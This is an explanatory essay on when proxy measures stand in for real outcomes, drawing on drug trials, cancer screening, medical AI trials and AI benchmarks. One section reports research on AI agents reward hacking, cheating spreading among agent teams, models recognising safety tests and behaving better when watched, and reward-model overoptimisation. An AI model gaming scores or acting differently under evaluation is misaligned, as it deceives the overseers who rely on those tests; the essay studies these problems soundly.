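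The ILLUMINATE trial randomly assigned 15,067 high-risk patients to take a statin alone or with torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72 percent in the torcetrapib group and LDL had fallen by 25 percent, or about 22 mg/dL. By the statin rule, that fall in LDL alone should eventually cut major cardiovascular events by about 13 percent. Instead, they rose by 25 percent (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 44), and the death rate rose by 58 percent. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006, after a median of 550 days. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, a review by Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein (2021), reports 49 cardiovascular deaths and 40 deaths from other causes with torcetrapib, compared with 35 and 20 without it.

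Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. It has these effects even in animals that lack the protein it was designed to block, so the effects are specific to this drug. Short early studies had already shown the rise in blood pressure. Three later drugs block the same protein without these effects.

| Drug | Patients in main trial | Rise in HDL | Ratio of major events, drug to comparison |
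|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | 72% | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | about 30% | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | 95% | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | 138% | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) |

The HDL figures for the last two drugs come from earlier, smaller trials. Evacetrapib and anacetrapib also lowered LDL, while dalcetrapib barely changed it, so the last three rows don't establish that a large enough rise in HDL helps. Nurmohamed and colleagues attribute anacetrapib's benefit to lower LDL, partly because gene variants that change only HDL show no association with heart disease. Some of these researchers work for a company that is developing another drug of this type and promotes it for lowering LDL, but the genetic evidence doesn't depend on that drug.

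The new drugs also interfered with the measurement of the proxy. The usual laboratory test showed LDL 0.7 mmol per litre lower with anacetrapib, but a more accurate method, used on 2,000 patients, showed a difference of only 0.3. By the statin rule, a reduction of 0.7 predicts 16 percent fewer events and a reduction of 0.3 predicts 7 percent fewer. The actual reduction in the trial was 9 percent. LDL therefore predicted the benefit of anacetrapib fairly well once researchers measured it properly, but it failed badly for torcetrapib, a drug with the same target. Researchers could not have predicted this difference from the statin evidence and discovered it only through trials that counted events.

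AI developers face a similar problem when they use an old benchmark on a new generation of models. In 2024, OpenAI had developers check the 500 coding problems in SWE-bench Verified. The best systems at the time solved about a third of them, and by early 2026 the best model solved 80.9 percent. OpenAI then examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed. It reported in February 2026 that at least 59 percent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions.

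Those faulty tests matter little in a comparison between a model that solves 20 percent of the problems and one that solves 35 percent. But they could account for most of the 19 percent of problems that the best model still failed. A further gain might mean only that a model had produced the particular solution the tests require. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that the known regularities of deep learning, unlike the laws of physics, typically hold only in closely related settings. If so, developers should recheck a benchmark whenever they change how they build or train models. They can start with the tasks the new models fail and check whether the model or the test is at fault.

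### Changed surroundings

A proxy can fail even when the intervention stays the same. In the bowel cancer simulation by Sasieni and colleagues, moving 150 patients from late to early diagnosis lowered their death rate from 65 to 20 percent, which prevented about 68 deaths. If better drugs cut the death rate for late-stage cancer to 40 percent, the same 150 earlier diagnoses would prevent only 30 deaths.

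Webb and colleagues note that survival with advanced prostate cancer improved markedly in about five years, and that new drugs have lengthened survival with advanced ovarian cancer since the large UK screening trial. Better treatment can also make a proxy more useful. Early diagnosis brought little benefit in the liver cancer trials that Rebolj and colleagues reviewed, but if treatment of early liver cancer improved, a fall in late-stage diagnoses would become a better sign of benefit.

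Researchers disagree about how much the benefit of mammography has shrunk because treatment has improved. A UK panel estimated that screening prevents 43 deaths for every 10,000 women invited. According to *Harms and benefits of mammographic screening for breast cancer in Brazil*, a leader of drug trials put the figure at four, but that calculation relied on survival rates and probably overstated the effect of treatment. A new trial could settle this but would take about 20 years, and its treatments would probably be out of date by then too.

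The meaning of a stage can also depend on how doctors found the cancer. *Improved stage-specific survival in screen-detected breast cancer in Denmark* followed 32,827 women with breast cancer. For stages I to III, survival was similar whether the cancer was found through screening or symptoms. At stage IV, five-year survival was 74.7 percent for women diagnosed through screening, about 40 percentage points higher than for women diagnosed through symptoms. Lead time explains some of that gap. Surgeons also operated on 67 percent of the women diagnosed through screening and about a quarter of the others, perhaps because their cancers had spread less. A death rate calculated from symptomatic stage IV patients would therefore be wrong for those diagnosed through screening.

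After such a change, researchers can recheck a proxy without repeating every old trial. They can use recent patient records to update the death rates at each stage, separately for each route to diagnosis, and recalculate the expected benefit. This still assumes that earlier diagnosis causes the better survival.

A proxy can also stop working when an AI system is used on a different population. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an audit of a commercial algorithm that selected American patients for extra care. The algorithm used past spending on a patient's care as a proxy for illness. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. In a simulation, using a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

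### When a tool changes its users

AI can change the conditions in which a proxy is used by altering how people work. In late 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps, and afterwards used it for only some patients. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors were very experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the results.

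| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Patients with an adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed, so this loss seems to involve mostly small growths, like the gains in the randomised trials of AI colonoscopy.

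The study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

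Budzyń and colleagues told The Hospitalist that detection rates fell in several centres and for most of the doctors, which they take as a sign that behaviour really changed. They also found a larger fall in centres that started with higher rates. This second pattern is weak evidence, because a centre with an unusually high rate in one period tends to have a more ordinary rate in the next.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. The odds ratio, unadjusted for differences between patients,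 was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with an adjusted 0.69 in the Polish study.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between colonoscopies with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Doctors who usually have AI may search the screen less actively, then return to their old habits once they stop using it. But the Norwegian study used a different measure and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't confirm this.

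Such a change would distort trials of the AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the doctors find adenomas in 30 percent of patients with AI. AI would seem to add 7.6 percentage points to their current unaided rate of 22.4 percent, but the gain over their rate before AI arrived would be only 1.6 points. To measure the full effect of introducing AI, researchers would have to randomly assign whole centres or doctors to have it or not, and keep measuring how well the doctors do without it.

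### Pressure on the measure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways it can happen:

- *Regressional*: choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Meta privately tested 27 model versions on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025). If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.
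- *Extremal*: the link between proxy and outcome holds in the usual range but not at the extremes. Among chatbot answers of ordinary length, longer ones may be more useful, but a model trained to write the longest possible answers will produce padding.
- *Causal*: the proxy goes with the outcome but doesn't cause it, so changing the proxy achieves nothing. Dalcetrapib raised HDL without preventing heart attacks.
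- *Adversarial*: someone with a different goal exploits the measure. A surgeon ranked by patients' death rates can improve the ranking by turning away the sickest patients.

The ACCORD trial shows how hard it can be to tell which of these has happened. It enrolled 10,251 patients with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Their median haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 8.1 percent. Doctors aimed to bring it below 6.0 percent in the intensive-treatment group and to between 7.0 and 7.9 percent in the other. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports that the groups reached 6.4 and 7.5 percent. Yet 257 patients died in the intensive group and 203 in the other (hazard ratio 1.22, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46), and the investigators ended the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years.

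This looks like the extremal form, in which very low blood sugar is itself dangerous. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* links the deaths to episodes of low blood sugar, which were more common in the intensive group. But NEJM Journal Watch reports that few deaths could be attributed to them. Riddle and colleagues (2010) later found the excess deaths only among patients whose A1c stayed above 7 percent despite intensive treatment. The danger may therefore have come from efforts to reach the target, such as adding drugs when the first ones didn't work. That comparison isn't randomised, though, and patients who respond poorly to treatment may be sicker to begin with.

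The type of patient also mattered. An earlier British trial had found that strict blood sugar control reduced damage to small blood vessels in people newly diagnosed with diabetes, but the ACCORD patients had been ill for longer. A target that helps one group can harm another, so a health system that sets a stricter target needs to count deaths among patients like those it will treat to that target.

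### How optimising a score can make an AI worse

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured Goodhart's law in language models. Developers often train a language model to give answers that score well with a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. Collecting enough human ratings for the experiment would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model's answers to score well with the smaller ones.

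The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one with the best proxy score, the gain on the large model's score followed this curve:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, then falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and zero at d = 10. Beyond d = 10, the optimised answers are worse than the original model's.

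Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline or made it milder. A team that sees only the proxy score can't tell when quality has peaked, so it has to collect some human ratings during optimisation. The experiment couldn't show where the peak would be for real people, because it used another model to judge quality.

A benchmark score can also rise without any improvement in ability if the test questions or answers appear in a model's training data. This is called *contamination*, and it can happen by accident because developers train models on much of the public internet. In its 2026 review of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem for some tasks. This shows that the models had seen those tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

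Writing new questions of the same kind gives a better estimate of a model's ability than a contaminated benchmark does. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for a popular mathematics benchmark in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new questions, while the leading models of the time scored about the same. A contaminated benchmark can therefore still rank some models correctly, but we can't know that without testing them on new questions.

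### Agents that exploit the scoring or recognise a test

An AI agent can also raise its score in ways that defeat the purpose of the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 did this in about 30 percent of runs on one set of research tasks and in under 1 percent on another. The rates probably differed because the model could see the scoring code in the first set. A low rate on one set of tasks was therefore a poor guide to the rate on the other.

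How an agent behaves alone may also be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A company that plans to use agents in teams therefore has to test them in teams, even if each agent behaved well alone.

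Another weakness of safety tests is that models can often recognise them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

A proxy can stop working if models behave differently when they notice a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 not to act covertly against its instructions. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

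Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of cases when it recognises a test and in 10 percent of other cases, including real use. If it recognises 20 percent of tests, the measured rate is 8.2 percent. If a later version recognises 80 percent of tests but is otherwise unchanged, the measured rate falls to 2.8 percent while the rate in real use stays at 10 percent. More realistic tests would narrow the gap between the two rates, but a later model may learn to recognise those tests too. Developers therefore also need to examine a random sample of what their models do in real use, much as product teams audit changes they released based only on a test score.

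## When is a proxy good enough to act on, and what should a claim report?

Doctors, regulators and product teams often have to decide about a new tool before anyone knows how it affects the target outcome. People may be harmed if the decision relies on a proxy that later fails, but waiting deprives them of something that might have helped. Since 1992, the United States has dealt with this problem through *accelerated approval*, in which the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a reasonably likely surrogate. The company must then run a *confirmatory trial* to show that patients benefit.

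### What early action can gain

The FDA created this route at the height of the HIV epidemic, as the Institute for Progress notes. Many patients would have died before a trial that counted deaths could finish. HIV also turned out to have an unusually good proxy, *viral load*, the amount of virus in the blood. The virus damages the immune system by copying itself, and HIV drugs block that copying, so lowering viral load is the main way they help patients survive. Trials linked larger, longer-lasting falls in viral load to fewer AIDS cases and deaths, and the FDA came to accept a sustained fall as grounds for full approval. Researchers could then compare new drug combinations within about a year. They still had to watch for side effects, which viral load doesn't measure.

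Using bone density as a proxy may bring a similar gain for osteoporosis, which makes bones break easily. In a second article, the Institute for Progress reports that a trial counting fractures typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, often runs for three to five years or more, and costs upwards of $500 million. A trial measuring bone density might need 500 to 1,000 people, less than 18 months and under $100 million. To check the proxy, a group of academics pooled data on more than 150,000 people from 50 randomised trials. For both spine fractures and other fractures, at least one measure of bone density had an R² above 0.65. The FDA accepted the proxy in December 2025, 12 years after the project began.

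The group needed no new trials and spent only about $2 million. Its slowest task was collecting old data from the companies that held them. The institute argues that too few people do this work because whoever validates a proxy bears the full cost, and any company can then use it.

A smaller trial also gives less information about side effects. Merck tested the osteoporosis drug odanacatib in more than 16,000 women. The drug met its effectiveness goals, but Merck abandoned it because an analysis showed a higher risk of stroke. A bone density trial with 1,000 people would probably have missed that risk. Bone density has also failed as a proxy before, when fluoride made bones denser but more brittle and so didn't prevent fractures. The institute considers fluoride an exception, because nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that build or break down bone. A drug that worked another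 way would need its own fracture trial.

For cancer drugs, proxies save less time. *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) compared the trials behind 188 approved uses of cancer drugs. After adjustment for recruitment speed and the number of treatments patients had already had, trials measuring progression-free survival were 11 months shorter than trials measuring survival. Trials measuring the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink, were 19 months shorter. Those months matter a lot to someone with a fatal cancer if the drug works.

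### What happened to the cancer drugs

Kim and Prasad (2015) examined 54 approvals of cancer drugs from 2008 to 2012, of which 36 were based on a proxy, according to The ASCO Post. After a median of 4.4 years, researchers had shown that 5 of the 36 drugs lengthened survival and 18 did not. The effect of the other 13 on survival was still unknown. More than half of the 36 had received regular approval, so the problem isn't confined to accelerated approval.

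An FDA spokeswoman replied that drugs can show their benefit through "a variety of endpoints, not just overall survival", as RAPS reported. It is fair to count outcomes other than survival, since a drug that relieves pain helps patients even if they live no longer. But a smaller tumour on a scan doesn't prove that patients feel better, and trials often don't report whether they do. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 confirmatory trials behind regular approvals. Only 35 reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

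Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed more recent approvals, as described in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). The table compares their findings with those of Tibau and colleagues. Both teams counted each approved use of a drug separately.

| | Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff | Tibau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years of accelerated approval | 2013–2017 | 1992–2022 |
| Approved uses | 46 | 166 |
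| Converted to regular approval | 63% | 61% |
| Withdrawn | 22% | 18% |
| Still undecided | 15% | 20% |
| Benefit shown | Clinical benefit in 43% of all uses | Longer survival in 33% of converted uses |

In the first column, the FDA gave regular approval to 63 percent of the uses, but only 43 percent had shown a clinical benefit, so at least one use in five received regular approval without showing one. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff also examined all 48 conversions to regular approval for drugs first approved between 2013 and 2023. Only 40 percent were based on survival, while 44 percent were based on progression-free survival and most of the rest on tumour shrinkage. In many cases, then, the company had confirmed one proxy with another.

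Confirmatory trials have often been late. Healio's *Few cancer drugs demonstrate OS benefit at time of FDA approval* (2015) quotes Kim and Prasad on a 2009 government audit of more than 400 follow-up studies that the FDA had requested for drugs approved on surrogates. Years later, about 30 percent of the studies were unfinished or had been stopped early, and the FDA had never used its power to remove a product.

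Tibau and colleagues found that conversion took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it wasn't. Since December 2022, the FDA has had the authority to require that the trial be under way before approval. Conversion was also faster for drugs that lengthened survival (2.2 years, versus 3.7 for the others), so a long delay is a warning sign. The FDA has become faster at removing failures, with the time to withdrawal falling from 9.9 to 3.6 years among approvals from 2013 to 2017.

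### Most of the benefit came from three approvals

These are percentages of drugs, and one very good drug can outweigh several useless ones. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) instead estimated the effect on patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. About 178,700 of them received a cancer drug under accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. Only 45 percent got a drug that lengthened survival for their type of cancer, and 17 percent got a drug for a use that the company later withdrew.

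Yet early access added an estimated 76,000 years of life, or about five months per patient on average. Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, accounted for 68 percent of the gain. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. That cost per year ranged from $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

The estimate of life gained may be somewhat high, because when a prescription could have been for several uses, Naci and colleagues assigned it to one that lengthened survival. Still, early access can do a lot of good overall even when most of the patients who receive it live no longer. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable, reporting better outcomes in ordinary practice for most of the drugs with accelerated approval that it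 examined. Three of the four researchers work for the drug company Genentech. Outside a trial, patients who receive a new drug may also differ from those who receive an older one.

### A decision over five years

An invented example shows how to weigh speed against certainty. A hospital is considering an AI tool that has improved a proxy. Based on past experience with similar tools, the hospital thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the tool brings 10 units of benefit a year and a 30 percent chance that it does 15 units of harm a year. A unit might be one year of healthy life. A one-year trial would show which is true. The hospital looks five years ahead and has three options.

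Adopt the tool for good: 5 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15) = 12.5

Wait a year for the trial, then adopt the tool if it works: 0.7 × 4 × 10 = 28

Adopt the tool now, run the trial and withdraw the tool if it fails: 2.5 + 28 = 30.5

Running the trial matters far more than adopting early. Adopting now instead of waiting adds 2.5 units, the expected gain in the first year. Running the trial and acting on its result adds 18 units, because it spares patients four years of possible harm.

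| Expected benefit over five years | If the harm is 15 a year | If the harm is 30 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt for good | 12.5 | −10 |
| Wait for the trial | 28 | **28** |
| Adopt, test and withdraw if it fails | **30.5** | 26 |

With the larger harm, the hospital should expect to lose 2 units in the first year, so waiting is better. In general, adopting during the trial beats waiting when the chance of benefit is greater than:

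yearly harm / (yearly harm + yearly benefit)

This gives 15/25, or 60 percent, for the smaller harm and 30/40, or 75 percent, for the larger one. So a proxy that is good enough for a tool with mild failures can be too weak for one with serious failures. The sizes of the harm and the benefit are partly value judgements, which is why expert panels could read the same evidence on AI colonoscopy and give different advice.

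The third option assumes that the trial still happens and that the hospital withdraws the tool if it fails. If the hospital might skip either step and then keep the tool for good, adopting early beats waiting only when the chance that it does both is above 86 percent. Delay also matters. If adoption removes the pressure to finish the trial, and the trial takes two years instead of one, the expected benefit falls from 30.5 to 26, which is worse than waiting. The record of cancer drugs gives little reason to assume that hospitals will follow through promptly.

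Early adoption can also make a trial harder to run, because doctors who like a tool may refuse to work without it. Some programmers METR tried to recruit refused to work without AI tools. Withdrawing a tool also can't undo any permanent harm it has caused.

A hospital can protect the trial by offering the tool only within it, so that it can't keep using the tool without running the trial. Medicare took a similar approach with aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug with a list price of $56,000 a year that the FDA approved in 2021. The drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain, but large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, Medicare limited coverage of drugs approved on this proxy to patients in randomised trials that measured meaningful outcomes. The manufacturer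 later withdrew aducanumab. In the invented example, giving the tool to a random half of patients in the first year yields 29.25 units with the smaller harm and 27 with the larger one, each halfway between the results of waiting and of adopting the tool for everyone.

### When the outcome itself arrives quickly

We lose little by waiting to measure the target outcome if it is common and happens soon. In hospitals, even death can meet both conditions. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that estimates a patient's risk of dying from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The trial randomly assigned 15,965 patients in Taiwan, who were under the care of 39 doctors. In one group, the doctors received the AI's report and a warning about each patient whose risk was above a set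 level, while in the other group they received neither.

Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the alert group and 4.3 percent in the other group had died (hazard ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.99). If the groups were equal in size, that is about 56 fewer deaths. The reduction was concentrated among patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.90), as one would expect if the warnings caused it. Those patients also received more intensive care. The cardiologist Eric Topol had just reviewed 88 randomised trials of medical AI, and none had deaths as its main outcome (*When medical AI is lifesaving*).

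The result is encouraging but fragile, because the upper limit of the interval is close to 1. A secondary finding was that, among high-risk patients, 0.2 percent of the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4 percent of the other group. Chance has probably exaggerated this reduction of more than 90 percent, because there were so few deaths. Several of the researchers could also profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system buy the AI.

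Lin and colleagues don't know exactly how the alerts saved lives. In the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023), Khera, who directs a cardiovascular data laboratory at Yale, suggests that the extra attention and testing may matter more than the AI's predictions. This is consistent with the claim that patients benefited, because an alert is supposed to attract attention. But it matters to a hospital choosing what to buy, since a simpler and cheaper warning score might attract the same attention. The alerts may also have left doctors with less time for patients without them, since the same doctors could have patients in both groups. If so, part of the gap would come from worse care in the comparison group, and it would shrink once every patient had the alert.

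No one seems to have repeated the trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, includes no other randomised trial that reports fewer deaths as its main result. The closest later evidence is a study by Nahass and colleagues of alerts that automatically call an emergency team to patients who seem to be getting worse. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports fewer deaths in hospital with these alerts, but this association may also reflect other changes in care.

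Several of the Taiwanese researchers then ran a trial of a different ECG alert, one that warns of a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 13,631 hospital patients. Doctors newly diagnosed the condition in 1.5 percent of patients with the alert and 1.1 percent without it. Deaths within 30 days did not differ (hazard ratio 1.00, interval 0.84 to 1.17).

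The trial had little chance of detecting a reduction in deaths, so it is weak evidence for another case of detection without benefit. The alert led to about 28 additional diagnoses. Even if treatment had saved one in five of those patients within a month, there would have been only five or six fewer deaths out of roughly 300. The alert did help doctors use heart ultrasound more effectively. About 17 percent of patients in each group had an ultrasound, but among high-risk patients who had one, the scan found the condition in 34 percent with the alert and 20 percent without it. A hospital short of ultrasound appointments could value that improvement without claiming that the alert saves lives.

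### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a proxy only if researchers disclose what it stands for and how well it has been tested. In medicine, readers often can't find out how well a surrogate has been tested. The FDA lists more than 200 surrogates that it has accepted or would accept, but the Federation of American Scientists objects that the list doesn't give the strength of the evidence for each. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the review found no published analysis linking treatment effects on the surrogate to effects on patients. Only 3 of the other 15 had consistently strong links. The Duke Clinical Research Institute's *From Survival to Significance* reports that experts who met at Duke University in October 2025 called for a formal system for grading surrogates.

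Two checklists published in 2024 cover trials that rely on a surrogate. One extends SPIRIT, the standard checklist for a trial's protocol, which researchers write before the trial begins. The other extends CONSORT, the checklist for reporting the results. Researchers who follow them state that the main outcome is a surrogate, name the target outcome it replaces, explain why they chose the surrogate and cite the evidence that it is valid. A trial can satisfy every item and still rest on a poor surrogate, but readers will have the information to recognize that.

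For AI benchmarks, Raman and colleagues propose a similar document called a BenchmarkCard. The benchmark's designers fill in one part, describing what it tests. Anyone considering an AI system then fills in the other, saying whether the tested conditions hold in their setting. The table condenses the example Raman and colleagues give, which uses the written medical scenarios from the Oxford chatbot trial.

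| Question | The benchmark | Does this hold when patients use a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Who created the examples? | Three doctors wrote them and four reviewed them | No, patients write their own messages |
| Do they contain all the information needed? | Yes | Partly, since patients may leave things out |
| Is there a conversation? | No, a single message | No, patients go back and forth with the chatbot |
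| Is the AI's answer the final decision? | Yes | No, the patient decides |
| What is the outcome? | The share of correct answers | No, the result also depends on what patients do |

Raman and colleagues call the first three rows task assumptions, which researchers can test with conversations alone. The last two, outcome assumptions, require data on what people do afterwards. In the *staged evaluation* they propose, a team first compares the card with its own setting. It then collects a modest number of real conversations, measures the drop in performance and improves the system. Finally, it ranks the outcome assumptions by importance and tests the most important in behavioural studies or randomised trials. This order saves money because a team can discover that a chatbot fails with patients' own messages before paying for a trial.

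A team can sometimes change the setting instead of the test. If patients forget the chatbot's advice, for example, reminders might bring their decisions closer to its answers. Raman and colleagues also want a public database of trials, so that teams don't have to test the same assumption twice. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the cards improve decisions.

The final stage of their procedure also needs a comparison group, like the one in the Oxford trial. They say a team can safely deploy a system once its performance in use roughly matches its benchmark performance, but a close match doesn't show that the system helps anyone.

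### Seven questions for a claim of benefit

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) advises policymakers to ask what a company claims, what it tested and whether the two match. A claim that an AI system benefits people needs a few more questions:

1. What is the target outcome, for which people and over what period?
2. What did the researchers measure, and among whom did they count it?
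3. What happened to similar people without the AI, and did chance decide who got it?
4. In past trials of similar tools, did a gain of this size on the proxy reliably bring a gain in the target outcome? (The surrogate threshold effect gives the minimum size.)
5. What harm could the tool do that the proxy would miss, including to people who don't use it?
6. Could researchers measure the target outcome directly, and how long would it take?
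7. If people adopt the tool now, who will run the trial, when will it report, and what result would make them stop?

A hypothetical company sells hospitals an alert for sepsis, a condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. The company claims that the alert detects sepsis earlier and cuts deaths from it by a fifth. Its evidence comes from a year-long randomised trial of 20,000 patients at one hospital. The software assessed every patient, but doctors received alerts for only half of them.

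| Per 10,000 patients | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with sepsis | 500 | 600 |
| Diagnosed within six hours of arrival | 240 | 360 |
| Given antibiotics | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Deaths among patients diagnosed with sepsis | 100 (20%) | 96 (16%) |
| **Deaths within 30 days, all patients** | **300** | **295** |

The target outcome is survival, but the company measured deaths only among diagnosed patients, and the alert added 100 patients to that group. The death rate did fall by a fifth, from 20 to 16 percent. But if all 100 had mild infections and would have survived anyway, their addition alone would have lowered the rate to 16.7 percent. The claim of earlier detection has the same weakness, because as many as 100 of the 120 additional early diagnoses could be people whom doctors would never have diagnosed without the alert.

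Because patients were randomly assigned, the comparison of all patients is fair unless alerts drew doctors away from the other group. The ratio of deaths in that comparison is 0.98, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.15. The ECG trial makes it plausible that an alert can save lives, but it tested a different alert and can't show whether earlier sepsis diagnosis improves survival. A claim based on the proxy would need a set of past trials of sepsis alerts.

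The count of early diagnoses also leaves out the harm from treating more people. If everyone diagnosed with sepsis received antibiotics, 200 additional patients without that diagnosis received them too. Some of them may have needed the drugs, but others risked side effects without benefiting.

Researchers could test directly whether the alerts reduce deaths. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent fall in deaths, from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of patients, they would need about 48,000 patients in each group. Five hospitals of this size could enrol that many in about a year, and each patient needs only 30 days of follow-up. In the meantime, the first hospital could keep showing the alerts for a random half of its patients, after agreeing in writing on the result that would make it switch them off. Until then, the strongest claim supported by the evidence is that, in a randomised trial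 at one hospital, the alerts led doctors to diagnose sepsis within six hours in 360 of every 10,000 patients rather than 240, and to give more patients antibiotics, but that the effect on deaths within 30 days could have been anything from a 16 percent reduction to a 15 percent increase.
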